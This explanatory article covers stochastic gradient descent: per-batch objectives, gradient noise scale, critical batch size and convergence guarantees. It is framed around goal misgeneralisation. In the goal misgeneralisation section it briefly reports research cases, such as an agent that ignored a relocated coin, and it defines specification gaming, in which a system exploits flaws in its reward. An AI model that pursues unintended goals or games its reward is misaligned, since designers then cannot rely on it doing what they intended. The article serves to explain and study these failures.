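# Goal misgeneralisation in stochastic gradient descent: how the objective changes from batch to batch, and why training can still reach the intended result

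## What does it mean that the objective changes with every batch?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a machine-learning model to data through many small corrections, each of which uses only a few of the training examples. It goes back to a 1951 paper by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, and nearly every large neural network today is trained with SGD or a close variant. AI safety researchers worry about goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which a trained model keeps its skills in unfamiliar situations but uses them for something its designers did not intend.

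Each training step uses a different batch of examples, so each step reduces a slightly different objective. A large training run goes through hundreds of thousands of these objectives, yet it still tends to produce a model that does well on the data as a whole. Whether that model also does what its designers wanted is a separate question, with separate causes.

### From loss to update

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for good values for them. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018) starts with a program for identifying documents about politics. Every word in the program's vocabulary has a weight (one standard collection of news stories needs 47,152 weights). The program adds up the weights of the words in a document, subtracts a threshold τ, and labels the document "politics" if the result,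 h, is positive. The parameters are the weights and the threshold, written together as w.

The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. A common choice is log(1 + e^(−hy)), where h is the model's score and y is 1 for a political document and −1 for any other. The loss is almost zero for a confident right answer, about 0.69 when h = 0, and roughly the size of h for a confident wrong answer. This loss has a slope everywhere, whereas a count of mistakes, though a more natural measure, jumps from one whole number to the next and doesn't show which way to adjust a weight. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way.

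Write fᵢ(w) for the loss on example i, ∇ for the gradient, and n for the number of training examples. The full-gradient update is

w ← w − α · (1/n) · Σ ∇fᵢ(w), with the sum over all n examples,

and the SGD update is

w ← w − α · (1/b) · Σ ∇fᵢ(w), with the sum over the b examples in one batch.

The learning rate α multiplies the gradient to give the size of the step. A batch, or mini-batch, is the small set of training examples behind one update; in the simplest version of SGD, b is 1. One pass through all the data is an epoch, so the full-gradient method takes one step per epoch and SGD takes n/b. (Some textbooks, *Understanding Deep Learning* among them, leave out the division by b, which only changes what a given learning rate means.)

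### What a full gradient costs

An SGD update draws on less data than an update computed from the full dataset, and the main reason to prefer it is that it takes far less computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes training on 45 trillion tokens (small units of text or image) in batches of 100.6 million, which comes to about 447,000 updates. A single gradient over all 45 trillion tokens would take about as much computation as those 447,000 batch gradients together, but would produce only one update. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained on 33 trillion tokens with batches of at most 94.4 million, so no batch held more than about one part in 350,000 of the data. Runs like these do not use plain SGD. DeepSeek-V4's engineers used two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, which modify the gradient before applying it, but that gradient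 still comes from one batch.

Much of the work in computing a full gradient is also redundant. Bottou and colleagues imagine a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Computing the full gradient now takes ten times the work and gives exactly the same result, while SGD is unaffected because it still draws each distinct example with the same probability. Real data sets rarely contain exact copies, but many contain a lot of near-repetition. They also compared SGD, using one example at a time, with a more sophisticated full-data method on the news stories, and SGD's training loss fell far faster over the first ten epochs. However, they had to try several learning rates before they found a good one, and they note that the full-data method would overtake SGD given more epochs. The result fits their theory, in which the work needed to come within ε of the minimum of a well-behaved,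 bowl-shaped loss grows like n·log(1/ε) for the full gradient, where n is the number of training examples, and like 1/ε for SGD. SGD's work therefore doesn't depend on the size of the training set, though it grows faster as ε shrinks.

*Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations* (2025) notes, though, that practitioners seldom use a batch of one, because convergence is typically too slow. Bigger batches keep parallel hardware busy and give a steadier gradient, but they leave fewer updates for the same amount of data. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, describe a critical range beyond which a larger batch can make the model worse for a fixed budget of data or computation. In a line-fitting example on a course page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, the loss falls smoothly but slowly with the full batch, and quickly but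 unevenly with small batches.

### A new loss function at every step

The average in the SGD update is the gradient of the average loss over the b examples in the batch. That loss, as a function of the parameters, is the batch objective, so every step literally has its own objective. *Understanding Deep Learning* offers this as an alternative way to view SGD, as deterministic gradient descent on a "constantly changing loss function". A step can therefore reduce the batch's loss while increasing the loss over all the data. The book presents this partly as an advantage, because it lets the parameters escape a poor valley where full-gradient descent would stay.

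Kafka and Wilke (2019), in *Traversing the noise of dynamic mini-batch sub-sampled loss functions*, illustrate in one dimension how the loss function changes with the batch. They split a data set into four equal batches. Each batch gives a smooth curve with its own lowest point, and these points lie scattered around the lowest point of the full-data curve. Their experiments use a network with 83 weights and the 150 examples of the Iris data set, a classic collection of flower measurements. Those examples can form about 1.2 quadrillion different batches of ten, each with its own loss function. If every example is equally likely to enter the batch, the batch's loss and gradient equal, in expectation, those over all the data. Explaining why this is enough for training to make progress requires a separate argument.

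Training programs commonly shuffle the examples at the start of each epoch and cut the shuffled list into consecutive batches, rather than drawing each batch afresh from the whole data set. *Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations* also describes this routine. The resulting sequence of batches is called the data order. The shuffle uses a random number generator that starts from a single number, the seed, which usually determines the model's initial parameters as well. Researchers use the same seed across training methods to make comparisons fair. In *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026), a study of training algorithms, all methods that share a seed start from the same parameters and go through the data in the same order. They therefore use the same sequence of batch objectives, but after the first step they evaluate those objectives at different parameters.

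Shuffling departs slightly from the standard theory. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) describe SGD with a draw at each step that is independent of earlier draws. With shuffling, the draws are not independent, because an example cannot be drawn again until the next epoch. Bottou and colleagues warn that their analysis covers this case only during the first pass through the data.

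### Batch objective, training objective, intended goal

Above the batch objective stand two other standards for a model. The training objective is the average loss over all the training data, or over the distribution that the data come from. The intended goal is what the designers want the model to do, including in situations that the training data do not contain. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the next, and the politics classifier can go wrong in both places. (The cases that follow are invented.)

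Suppose that one in ten documents in the archive is about politics, but one batch contains only political documents, either by chance or because the data wasn't shuffled. The best way to minimise the objective for that batch is to lower τ without limit, so that the classifier labels every document as politics and the batch loss goes to zero. Across the whole archive, that classifier would be wrong nine times in ten.

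Suppose a classifier has finished a proper training run with a low loss on the whole archive. Its largest weights are on the names of the politicians who held office when the archive was compiled, because those names separate the two kinds of document very well. After an election, the classifier misses reports on the new government and flags a former minister's gardening column as political. These errors come from the archive rather than the batches, because the archive held too few documents that were about politics without mentioning these people, or that mentioned them without being about politics.

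The training objective also has a more familiar gap, between the average over the data and the average over the distribution. Bottou and colleagues illustrate it with a function that memorises the archive, returning the stored label for any document in the collection and an arbitrary answer for any other. It scores perfectly on the training data but has no guarantee of working on new documents. More data from the same source generally narrows this gap, but does little for the classifier that relies on names, because the added data contains the same names.

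### Goal misgeneralisation, and why a batch is not a new environment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as when an agent trained by reward keeps its capabilities out-of-distribution (on inputs unlike its training data) but pursues the wrong goal. One agent learned to reach the far end of a video-game level, where the coin had always been during training, and mostly ignored the coin once the researchers moved it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system. In the new setting, the model can still do the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other goal.

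On this second account, a "goal" is a description of behaviour, and the model need not represent it internally. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is well written. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in what its designers chose to reward.

It is debatable whether the politics classifier is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues consider goals and capabilities hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model matches labels and takes no actions. The test that Shah and colleagues propose would be whether a little extra training could adapt the classifier to the new government.

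Applying the term "goal misgeneralisation" to changes between batches extends its meaning. Both definitions compare a model's behaviour in training with its behaviour somewhere else, but successive batches are samples of the same training data. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online post about this research, argues that any moment at which a system acts can count as a test, with all its earlier experience as the training. That seems right, but such a test reveals a wrong goal only if the situation has changed in some way that matters, and batches from a well-shuffled, fixed data set differ by chance. The term fits better when the model's own behaviour alters the data that come next. For example, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees, and as it became good at this, it faced a world with almost no trees left for the first time.

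Batches may still affect goal misgeneralisation proper. Shah and colleagues consider two parameter settings that both do well on the training data but differ in the new situation. Which one a run reaches depends, they write, on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it favours) and on random effects such as the initial parameters. The data order is plausibly another such random effect, though how much it matters is an empirical question.

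The model also does not adopt a batch's objective as its goal, even for one step, because the update uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters. If all parameters start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, every document in the batch of political documents has h = 0, the slope of the batch's loss with respect to τ is 0.5, and the update moves τ from 0 to −0.05. The absurd optimum, with τ at minus infinity, is not used in the calculation. A full gradient over the archive would have moved τ to +0.04 instead, and later batches with the usual share of other documents will push it back up.

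After the update, the training program no longer uses that batch's loss function. The update leaves a slight shift in the parameters, one of hundreds of thousands in a large run. Langosco and colleagues stress that optimising a reward throughout training does not ensure that the model will pursue that reward rather than something that merely correlated with it. If a whole run of steps towards one objective does not determine the model's goal, it would be odd to infer a goal from a single step.

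## How different are the batch objectives from one another?

An update uses only the batch's gradient, so gradients are the first thing to compare between batches. How much batch gradients differ depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ.

If every word weight in the politics classifier is held at zero and only the threshold τ changes, the loss at τ = 0 has a slope in τ of 0.5 for a political document and −0.5 for any other. One document in ten is political, so the slope has an average of −0.4 and a variance of 0.09. As training raises τ, the average slope shrinks to −0.1 at τ = 1.4 and to zero at τ = 2.2, where the training objective is lowest. The variance is still 0.09 at both points, because the slopes for the two kinds of document always differ by 1. So as this classifier approaches its best threshold, the slope of a batch depends less on the average slope and more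 on which documents happen to be in the batch.

### From single examples to batches

With many parameters, the variance becomes a covariance matrix. Write gᵢ for the gradient on example i and G for the average of all the gᵢ, which is the gradient of the training objective. The covariance of single-example gradients is

Σ = the average over all i of (gᵢ − G)(gᵢ − G)ᵀ.

Each diagonal entry is the variance of one component of the gradient, and the other entries show which components vary together. For a model with a billion parameters, Σ has 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to write out in practice. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the average squared distance between a single-example gradient and G.

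Gradient noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and G. If the b examples in a batch are drawn independently, their deviations from G partly cancel, and the covariance of the batch gradient is Σ/b. The expected squared length of the noise is then tr(Σ)/b. Its typical length therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√b, so halving the noise takes a batch four times as large.

Shuffling makes the draws dependent. For a batch without repeats, Qian and Klabjan (2020), in *The Impact of the Mini-batch Size on the Variance of Gradients*, replace 1/b with the exact factor (n − b)/(b(n − 1)). This factor is zero when the batch contains all n examples. When the batch contains 1% of the data, the factor is about 1% smaller than 1/b, and large language models use batches that are a far smaller share of their data.

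Runs with different batch sizes pass through different parameters, so their Σ differs after the first step. Qian and Klabjan prove that in linear regression the variance of the batch gradient still falls as batch size increases, at every iteration. For a two-layer linear network, they could prove this only for batches above some size.

### The gradient noise scale

The length of the noise means little until one compares it with the length of G. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, use the ratio

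S = tr(Σ)/|G|².

This is the simple gradient noise scale, measured in examples or tokens. The expected squared length of the noise is S/b times |G|², so the two are equal when the batch size b is S. For the threshold of the politics classifier, S is about 0.56 at τ = 0. It rises to 9 when the average slope is −0.1 and to 900 when it is −0.01. McCandlish and colleagues expected S to grow in neural networks too, because G shrinks as the loss approaches a minimum while Σ may change little, and their measurements mostly confirmed this.

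The ratio comes from a calculation of how much one update can achieve. Let L be the training objective at the current parameters and H its Hessian, the matrix that gives the curvature in every direction. After an update with learning rate α, the expected training objective is approximately

L − α|G|² + ½α²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/b).

The noise averages to zero, so it has no effect on the gain, α|G|². It does add to the last term, because the loss curves upwards and a random displacement therefore raises it on average. The best learning rate balances the gain against this cost. With that rate, the expected reduction in loss is

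ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + S_H/b), where S_H = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

and ΔL_max is the reduction from a noise-free gradient. The best learning rate shrinks by the same factor, 1 + S_H/b. S_H is a noise scale in which each direction has a weight according to its curvature. If the curvature is the same in all directions, H cancels and S_H equals S. McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but in their experiments the two quantities typically differed by only a small constant factor, and S is much cheaper to measure.

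To measure S, one compares gradients at two batch sizes. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/b, so two sizes b₁ < b₂, with gradients g₁ and g₂, give two equations in two unknowns:

|G|² ≈ (b₂|g₂|² − b₁|g₁|²)/(b₂ − b₁)

tr(Σ) ≈ (|g₁|² − |g₂|²)/(1/b₁ − 1/b₂).

Large training runs produce both gradients with almost no extra computation because they split each batch across many processors. Each processor computes a small-batch gradient, and the average over processors is the large-batch gradient. Estimates from a single batch are erratic (the one for |G|² can even be negative), so researchers average each of the two quantities over many batches before dividing one by the other.

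### A worked case

If the noise scale is 1,000,000 tokens and a batch has 32,768, S/b is 30.5 and the noise is √30.5 ≈ 5.5 times as long as G. In a space with many dimensions, the noise is nearly perpendicular to G, so the batch gradient is about √31.5 ≈ 5.6 times as long as G. The cosine of the angle between the batch gradient and G is then typically 1/5.6 ≈ 0.18, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine between the gradients of two separate batches is about 1/31.5, or 0.03. Larger batches with the same noise scale give the following values.

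| Batch size (tokens) | Noise length ÷ signal length | Cosine with true gradient | Cosine between two batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 5.5 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 262,144 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2,097,152 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

At the smallest size, the gradients of two batch objectives are almost perpendicular, even though the model is the same and the batches come from the same data. A small step against one batch's gradient still lowers the other batch's loss on average, but only by about 3% as much as it lowers the first's.

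These cosines are typical only if the noise is spread over many directions. If most of it were in a few directions, the angle would vary a lot from batch to batch. The calculation also treats tokens as independent draws, but tokens from the same document are not independent. If documents have 4,096 tokens each, a batch of 32,768 tokens contains eight independent draws rather than 32,768. The ratio still holds if the measurement of the noise scale also compared batches of whole documents, because a million tokens is 244 documents, and 244/8 is again 30.5. However, S does not support any conclusion about the gradient of a single token.

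### Measured noise scales

The worked case resembles the smallest language-model batches in a recent set of measurements. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) released noise-scale records in *OpenGNS* from 433 training runs on models with 11 million to 1 billion parameters. The models were image classifiers (ResNets), language models (GPTs), and diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

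| Model | Training data | Runs | Typical noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet classifier | CIFAR-10 | 180 | up to tens of thousands of images |
| GPT language model | FineWeb | 178 | up to about 1,000,000 tokens |
| Diffusion transformer | ImageNet | 75 | hundreds of images |

The rows are hard to compare because their units differ, and an image and a token are very different amounts of data. Within each row, the noise scale grew as the loss fell. Larger models ended with higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses, since models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss.

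The measured noise scale also depends on the learning rate. When Aach and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 8 and 16 for one language model with a fixed batch size, the measured noise scale changed by nearly a factor of ten. A learning rate that is too small for the batch size keeps the run in a narrow region around its current parameters, which inflates the measurement. Runs with well-chosen learning rates followed nearly the same curve, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of up to 16. A noise scale therefore describes a model at a certain point in a certain kind of run, and a figure for language models in general would mean little.

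Most configurations in OpenGNS have only one seed, though Aach and colleagues repeated the classifier runs with a second seed and found almost identical noise scales. The bigger limitation is that its models are smaller than production models. *LIBRA* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, reports that Llama 3 went from 4 million to 16 million tokens per batch, and MiniMax-01 from 16 million to 128 million. If the noise scale were still a million tokens, the noise in a 16-million-token batch would be a quarter as long as the signal, but the noise scale could be quite different for models of that size.

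### Does the noise scale predict the best batch size?

Engineers care about the noise scale mostly as a cheap estimate of something else, the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns. McCandlish and colleagues define it through whole training runs. They train to the same performance with many batch sizes, record the number of updates and the number of examples that each run needs, and fit the curve

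(updates/minimum updates − 1) × (examples/minimum examples − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of updates. A run at that size needs twice the minimum of each. Only theory connects the critical batch size, which describes the results of training, to the noise scale, which describes gradients at given parameters. In McCandlish and colleagues' own experiments, the two agreed to within about a factor of ten, for critical batch sizes that ranged from 20 images for a small autoencoder to thousands and millions for harder tasks.

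Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested the noise scale on OLMo 1B and 7B, two language models with public training data. They continued training from each saved checkpoint in several branches, multiplying the batch size by k and the learning rate by √k, and compared the losses after 2 billion tokens. Their critical batch size is the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size. It started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens, for both models. The noise scale at the checkpoints was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the 7B model it didn't follow the same trend.

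Aach and colleagues reply that this test is more lenient than the original definition and measures something closer to the largest batch at which training still works. They define the critical batch size as the one at which reaching a given loss takes 20% more data than with the smallest batch. By that standard, the noise scale still underestimated the critical batch size for language and diffusion models, but not by orders of magnitude. It overestimated the critical batch size for the image classifiers, though this gap largely closed when they allowed a 50% loss of efficiency, as McCandlish and colleagues had.

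The objection has some force, because at 16.8 million tokens per update, a branch of 2 billion tokens has only about 120 updates, and Merrill and colleagues admit that they chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily. But they also trained the 1B model from the start with 4,096 documents in every batch. This run took 75% fewer updates than one with 1,024 documents per batch and ended with a loss of 2.5506 instead of 2.5486, though it did somewhat worse on question-answering data. If returns had begun to diminish at batches hundreds of times smaller, removing three quarters of the updates should have raised the loss much more. So the choice of definition probably explains only part of the gap. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) similarly treats the simple noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimator.

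### Why a noisy gradient can still give an efficient step

In McCandlish and colleagues' theory, small batches reduce the loss more per token than large ones, so a cosine of 0.18 does not mean that most of the computation is wasted. If curvature is equal in all directions, so that S_H = S, the best step on a batch of 32,768 tokens achieves 1/31.5 of the reduction that a noise-free gradient would. A batch of a million tokens achieves half of it, about sixteen times as much, but uses thirty times as many tokens, so the smaller batch does nearly twice as well per token. For a batch of b tokens, the reduction per token is proportional to 1/(b + S), which falls as b grows. Noisier batches require more updates, and each update must be small, because a learning rate more than twice the best value for that batch size makes the expected loss go up.

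The noise scale's failures as a predictor are most likely due to curvature. S weights noise equally in every direction, but noise does much more harm along a steeply curved direction than along one in which the loss is nearly flat. Suppose the signal lies in directions with a curvature of 1 and the noise in directions with a curvature of 100. Then S_H is 100 times S, and larger batches remain worthwhile far beyond the size that S suggests. If the curvatures are the other way round, S is 100 times too high. The OLMo result would fit the first case, although Merrill and colleagues did not measure S_H. Aach and colleagues also suspect uneven curvature, and note that very unequal word frequencies are known to produce it in language models.

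Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, provide evidence that a few directions can matter a great deal. Partway through training a language model, they increased the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, which raised the loss above that of a run that kept the small batches. They then repeated the increase but kept small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved of about 85 million directions. When the increase came in roughly the first three quarters of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. The effect disappeared near the end of training, as the learning rate decayed. Dang and colleagues selected the directions by curvature and ignored differences in noise, so this isn't a direct test of S_H, but it does show why a single ratio summed over all directions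 can be misleading.

The optimiser also affects the critical batch size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found that it was much larger with Adam and K-FAC, which rescale the gradient before applying it, than with SGD. The derivation of S assumes plain SGD, but the OLMo and OpenGNS models were both trained with relatives of Adam, and Aach and colleagues measured the noise in the gradients before any rescaling.

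### The full loss along 10,000 updates

Comparing gradients shows how batch objectives differ at the current parameters, but not further along a step. Measuring that requires computing the full loss at points along the step, which SGD is designed to avoid. Mutschler and Zell (2021), in *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective*, did this for a small problem. They trained a ResNet-20, an image classifier, on 8% of CIFAR-10 (about 4,000 images) for 10,000 updates with batches of 128. For every update, they computed the loss on all the images at 167 points along the line through the current parameters in the direction of the step. This took the equivalent of 1.67 million passes through the data.

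Along almost every line, the full loss was close to a parabola whose shape changed little from one update to the next. Around the current parameters, the loss of the batch that had set the direction was always steeper than the full loss. In training without momentum (a running average of past gradients), it was also steeper than the losses of the other batches.

A batch's gradient is the direction in which that batch's own loss increases fastest, and part of this direction is noise specific to the batch. According to the formulas for gradient noise, the batch objective is on average about 1 + S/b times as steep in this direction as the training objective, which would be 31.5 times in the worked case. The objective of another batch, drawn independently, has on average the same slope in this direction as the training objective.

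One might think that the best use of a batch is to follow its gradient until its loss stops falling. Mutschler and Zell found that this exact line search worked poorly on the full loss. If the two curves bend equally, the lowest point of the batch's loss lies 1 + S/b times too far along the line. A constant learning rate of 0.05 did far better and landed close to the minimum of the full loss on most lines, because the distance to that minimum was almost proportional to the length of the batch gradient. (A rate of 0.1, which went well past the minimum each time, nevertheless trained the network better over the whole run.)

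The difference shrank as the batch size grew. At 512 images, an approximate line search on the batch's loss was nearly optimal. However, 512 images is about an eighth of this data set, and the calculation assumed that a run with larger batches would have passed through the same parameters. Mutschler and Zell obtained similar results with two other image classifiers, but caution that so few problems support only limited conclusions.

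## Why do steps on different objectives add up to progress on their average?

The gradient of a small batch can be almost perpendicular to the gradient of the training objective, and a step against it can raise the training loss. Any progress has to come from many steps together. The simplest case in which one can calculate the outcome exactly has a single parameter, x, and two batches. Batch A has the loss 4.5(x − 1)² and batch B has the loss 0.5(x + 3)². Every step uses one of them, with equal probability and independently of earlier steps. The training objective is their average, which works out to

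2.5(x − 0.6)² + 3.6.

Its lowest point is at x = 0.6, although batch A's is at 1 and batch B's is at −3.

### Two parabolas

Suppose that each step minimises its batch's loss completely. Then x jumps to 1 whenever batch A comes up and to −3 whenever batch B does. Its mean is −1, where the training loss is 10, compared with 3.6 at the best point. Averaging the two minimisers doesn't minimise the average loss because it ignores how fast each loss rises around its lowest point. Batch A's loss has a curvature of 9 and batch B's a curvature of 1, so A should count nine times as much as B, which gives the best point, (9 × 1 + 1 × (−3))/10 = 0.6.

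Curvature affects an SGD step because the step uses the slope, which is 9(x − 1) for batch A and x + 3 for batch B. With a learning rate η (the α of earlier formulas) of 0.01 and a start at x = 0, a step on A moves x to 0.09, and a step on B then moves it back to 0.0591. A single step on the average loss with twice the learning rate would have reached 0.06. The results differ only because B's slope changed as x moved from 0 to 0.09. The difference between the results is proportional to η² and the movement is proportional to η, so with a small enough learning rate, a step on A followed by a step on B does almost the same as one step on their average at twice the learning rate.

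To find where x ends up in the long run, write u for x − 0.6, its distance from the best point. The two possible updates become

after A: u ← (1 − 9η)u + 3.6η

after B: u ← (1 − η)u − 3.6η.

The terms with 3.6 cancel on average. Each step therefore multiplies the mean of u by 1 − 5η, just as a full-gradient step would multiply u itself, and the long-run mean of x is exactly 0.6. For the spread, squaring both updates and averaging them gives

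new mean of u² = (1 − 10η + 41η²) · (old mean of u²) − 28.8η² · (mean of u) + 12.96η².

In the long run the mean of u is zero, and the mean of u², which is then the variance of x, no longer changes. Setting the old and new values equal gives

variance of x = 12.96η/(10 − 41η).

The standard deviation of x is 0.29 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 0.12 at 0.01. The formula holds only for η below 10/41, and shuffled batches, which are not independent, would shift the mean slightly. The number 12.96 is the variance of the batch slopes at x = 0.6. A's slope there is −3.6 and B's is 3.6, so a step on either batch moves x away from that point. This variation in x adds 0.20 to the average training loss at the higher learning rate and 0.03 at the lower one. But the lower rate takes about 90 steps to bring the mean within 1% of its starting distance from 0.6, while the higher rate takes 16.

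### The expected effect of one step

The long-run mean was correct because the batch slopes average to the slope of the training objective at every x. Gradient estimates with this property are called unbiased. Batch gradients are unbiased for any loss function, as long as every example is equally likely to enter the batch. Biased gradients can lead a run to a different result.

Because the batch gradients are unbiased, the signal accumulates faster than the noise. Over k small steps, during which the gradient G of the training objective barely changes, the contributions of G add up to k|G|, while the noise from independent batches grows only in proportion to √k. With a noise scale of a million tokens and a batch of 32,768 tokens, the noise in each batch is about 5.5 times as large as G, so the accumulated signal is as large as the accumulated noise after about 30 steps.

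Over longer stretches, the gradient changes. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that for a quadratic loss with noise of constant variance, the mean of many SGD runs from the same starting point exactly follows the path of noiseless gradient descent. Their proof relies on the gradient being linear in the parameters, which is true only of quadratic losses, and most losses are not quadratic. The general theory therefore describes how the loss changes instead of how the parameters change.

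It assumes that the training objective L is smooth, which means that its curvature never exceeds some number λ in any direction. Moving from w to w′ then changes the loss by at most the amount that the slope predicts plus ½λ|w′ − w|². For w′ = w − ηg, where g is the gradient of a batch of b examples, averaging over all possible batches (written E) gives

E[L(w′)] ≤ L(w) − η|G|² + ½λη²|G|² + ½λη² · tr(Σ)/b.

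The terms after L(w) correspond to those in McCandlish and colleagues' formula for one update. The first is the decrease in loss from moving downhill, the second is the possible increase from overshooting, which can also happen with a full-gradient step, and the third is the increase from noise. The McCandlish formula is an approximation around the current parameters, whereas this inequality holds for steps of any length.

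The gain is proportional to η and the two terms that offset it are proportional to η², so a small enough learning rate makes the expected change in training loss negative wherever G isn't zero. How small it must be depends on the position. With η = 0.05, a step in the two-parabola example lowers the training loss on average from any x outside the range 0.21 to 0.81. Inside that range, G is too small to outweigh the effect of the noise, and a step raises the training loss on average.

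For neural networks, a single λ that covers the whole parameter space may not exist. In *Localize, Restart, Accelerate*, Dvinskikh, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note that curvature during neural-network training can rise with the length of the gradient, so they allow curvature up to L₀ + L₁|G|, where L₀ and L₁ are constants. A similar inequality still holds, but only for steps no longer than 1/L₁.

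### The noise floor

Now suppose that L is also strongly convex, so that it curves upwards in every direction with a curvature of at least μ. As the parameters approach the minimum, G shrinks but the noise generally doesn't. If the variance of the batch gradient never exceeds σ² and the learning rate is at most 1/λ, applying the inequality step after step gives

expected excess loss after k steps ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵏ · (initial excess loss) + ηλσ²/(2μ),

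where the excess loss is the training loss minus its lowest possible value. The initial excess fades exponentially, but the last term remains however long the run continues. This is the noise floor. Halving the learning rate halves it and roughly doubles the number of steps needed to get there. A larger batch also lowers the floor, because it lowers σ².

Late in language model training, increasing the batch size and reducing the learning rate seem almost interchangeable. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) compares runs that multiply the batch size by 16 with runs that divide the learning rate by 16 at the same point in training. The validation loss curves were very similar regardless of when the change was made.

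To reach the minimum itself, the learning rate must shrink towards zero, though not too fast. Robbins and Monro's classical conditions on the learning rates η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on are

Σηₖ = ∞ and Σηₖ² < ∞.

An infinite sum of learning rates lets the run cover any distance. A finite sum of their squares limits the total harm from noise, because each step adds noise in proportion to η². The schedule ηₖ = c/k meets both conditions. The schedule ηₖ = 0.1/k² shrinks too fast. In the two-parabola example, at least 36% of the starting distance between the mean of x and 0.6 would always remain. A schedule can meet both conditions and still be too slow to be useful. With ηₖ = 0.02/k, about 12% of the starting distance would remain after a billion steps.

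With a well-chosen c, the expected excess loss of a strongly convex objective falls at a rate of 1/k. Dvinskikh and colleagues give σ²/(με) as the benchmark for the number of noisy gradients needed to bring such a loss within ε of its minimum. For losses that are convex (bowl-shaped) but may be nearly flat at the bottom, the benchmark is σ²R²/ε², where R is the distance from the start to the solution. Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes ten times as many gradients in the strongly convex case and a hundred times as many in the convex case.

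Another way to remove noise is to average the parameters over many steps. In the two-parabola example with η = 0.05, x has a standard deviation of 0.29 at any one step, but its average over 1,000 consecutive steps has a standard deviation of 0.024. With η = 0.01, the average has a standard deviation of 0.023, so a fivefold difference in the learning rate hardly matters after averaging. Averaging works this well because the long-run mean of x is exactly at the minimum of the average loss. For losses that aren't quadratic, this is generally only approximately true.

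*Anytime Pretraining* (2026) tests this reasoning on language models. If learning-rate decay mainly removes noise, it should matter less with very large batches, which have little noise. At a batch size of 4,096, a constant learning rate with averaged parameters generally did better than the common cosine decay in runs longer than the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend for the model's size. Such large batches are a stress test of the theory and aren't a practical recommendation.

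### Guarantees with and without convexity

For convex losses, SGD with a suitable learning-rate schedule is guaranteed to bring the expected training loss as close to its minimum as one likes. Convexity also gives a guarantee that holds even if an opponent chooses the batches. If the gradients and parameters stay within fixed limits and the learning rate falls like 1/√k, then the average loss over K steps, measured on each new batch just before the update, exceeds that of the best fixed parameters on the same batches by at most a constant multiple of 1/√K. Random sampling is still necessary to turn good results on those batches into a low training objective.

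Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the theory promises much less. Adding up the one-step inequality over K steps gives

average of E|G|² over the run ≤ 2(L_start − L_min)/(ηK) + ηλσ².

With a learning rate proportional to 1/√K, the right-hand side falls like 1/√K, so a long enough run must pass through places where the gradient is small. But the gradient is also small at a poor local minimum, on a plateau, or at a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The inequality doesn't rule out a run that spends most of its time in such places. Experiments show that large networks usually reach a low training loss, but the mathematics of SGD alone doesn't explain why.

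Vyas and colleagues offer evidence that noise has little lasting effect on the route training takes when a model sees each example only once. They trained an image classifier and the language model GPT-2-small with small batches and then switched to large ones. After the switch, the loss dropped sharply and then followed nearly the same curve as in a run that used large batches from the start, with a delay in GPT-2's case. Their "golden path" hypothesis is that SGD takes noisy steps along roughly the same route as noiseless gradient descent. The hypothesis failed when they trained models on the same data repeatedly, and small batches then often ended at better solutions than large ones.

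### When all batches share a minimum

The two-parabola example has a noise floor because the batches' slopes differ at x = 0.6. If batch B's loss were 0.5(x − 1)² instead, both batches would have their minimum at x = 1. A step on A would then multiply the distance from 1 by 1 − 9η, and a step on B would multiply it by 1 − η. With η = 0.05, these factors are 0.55 and 0.95, so every step brings x closer. After 20 steps, the typical distance is 0.6% of the original distance. The learning rate never has to shrink, because both slopes, and therefore the noise, go to zero at x = 1.

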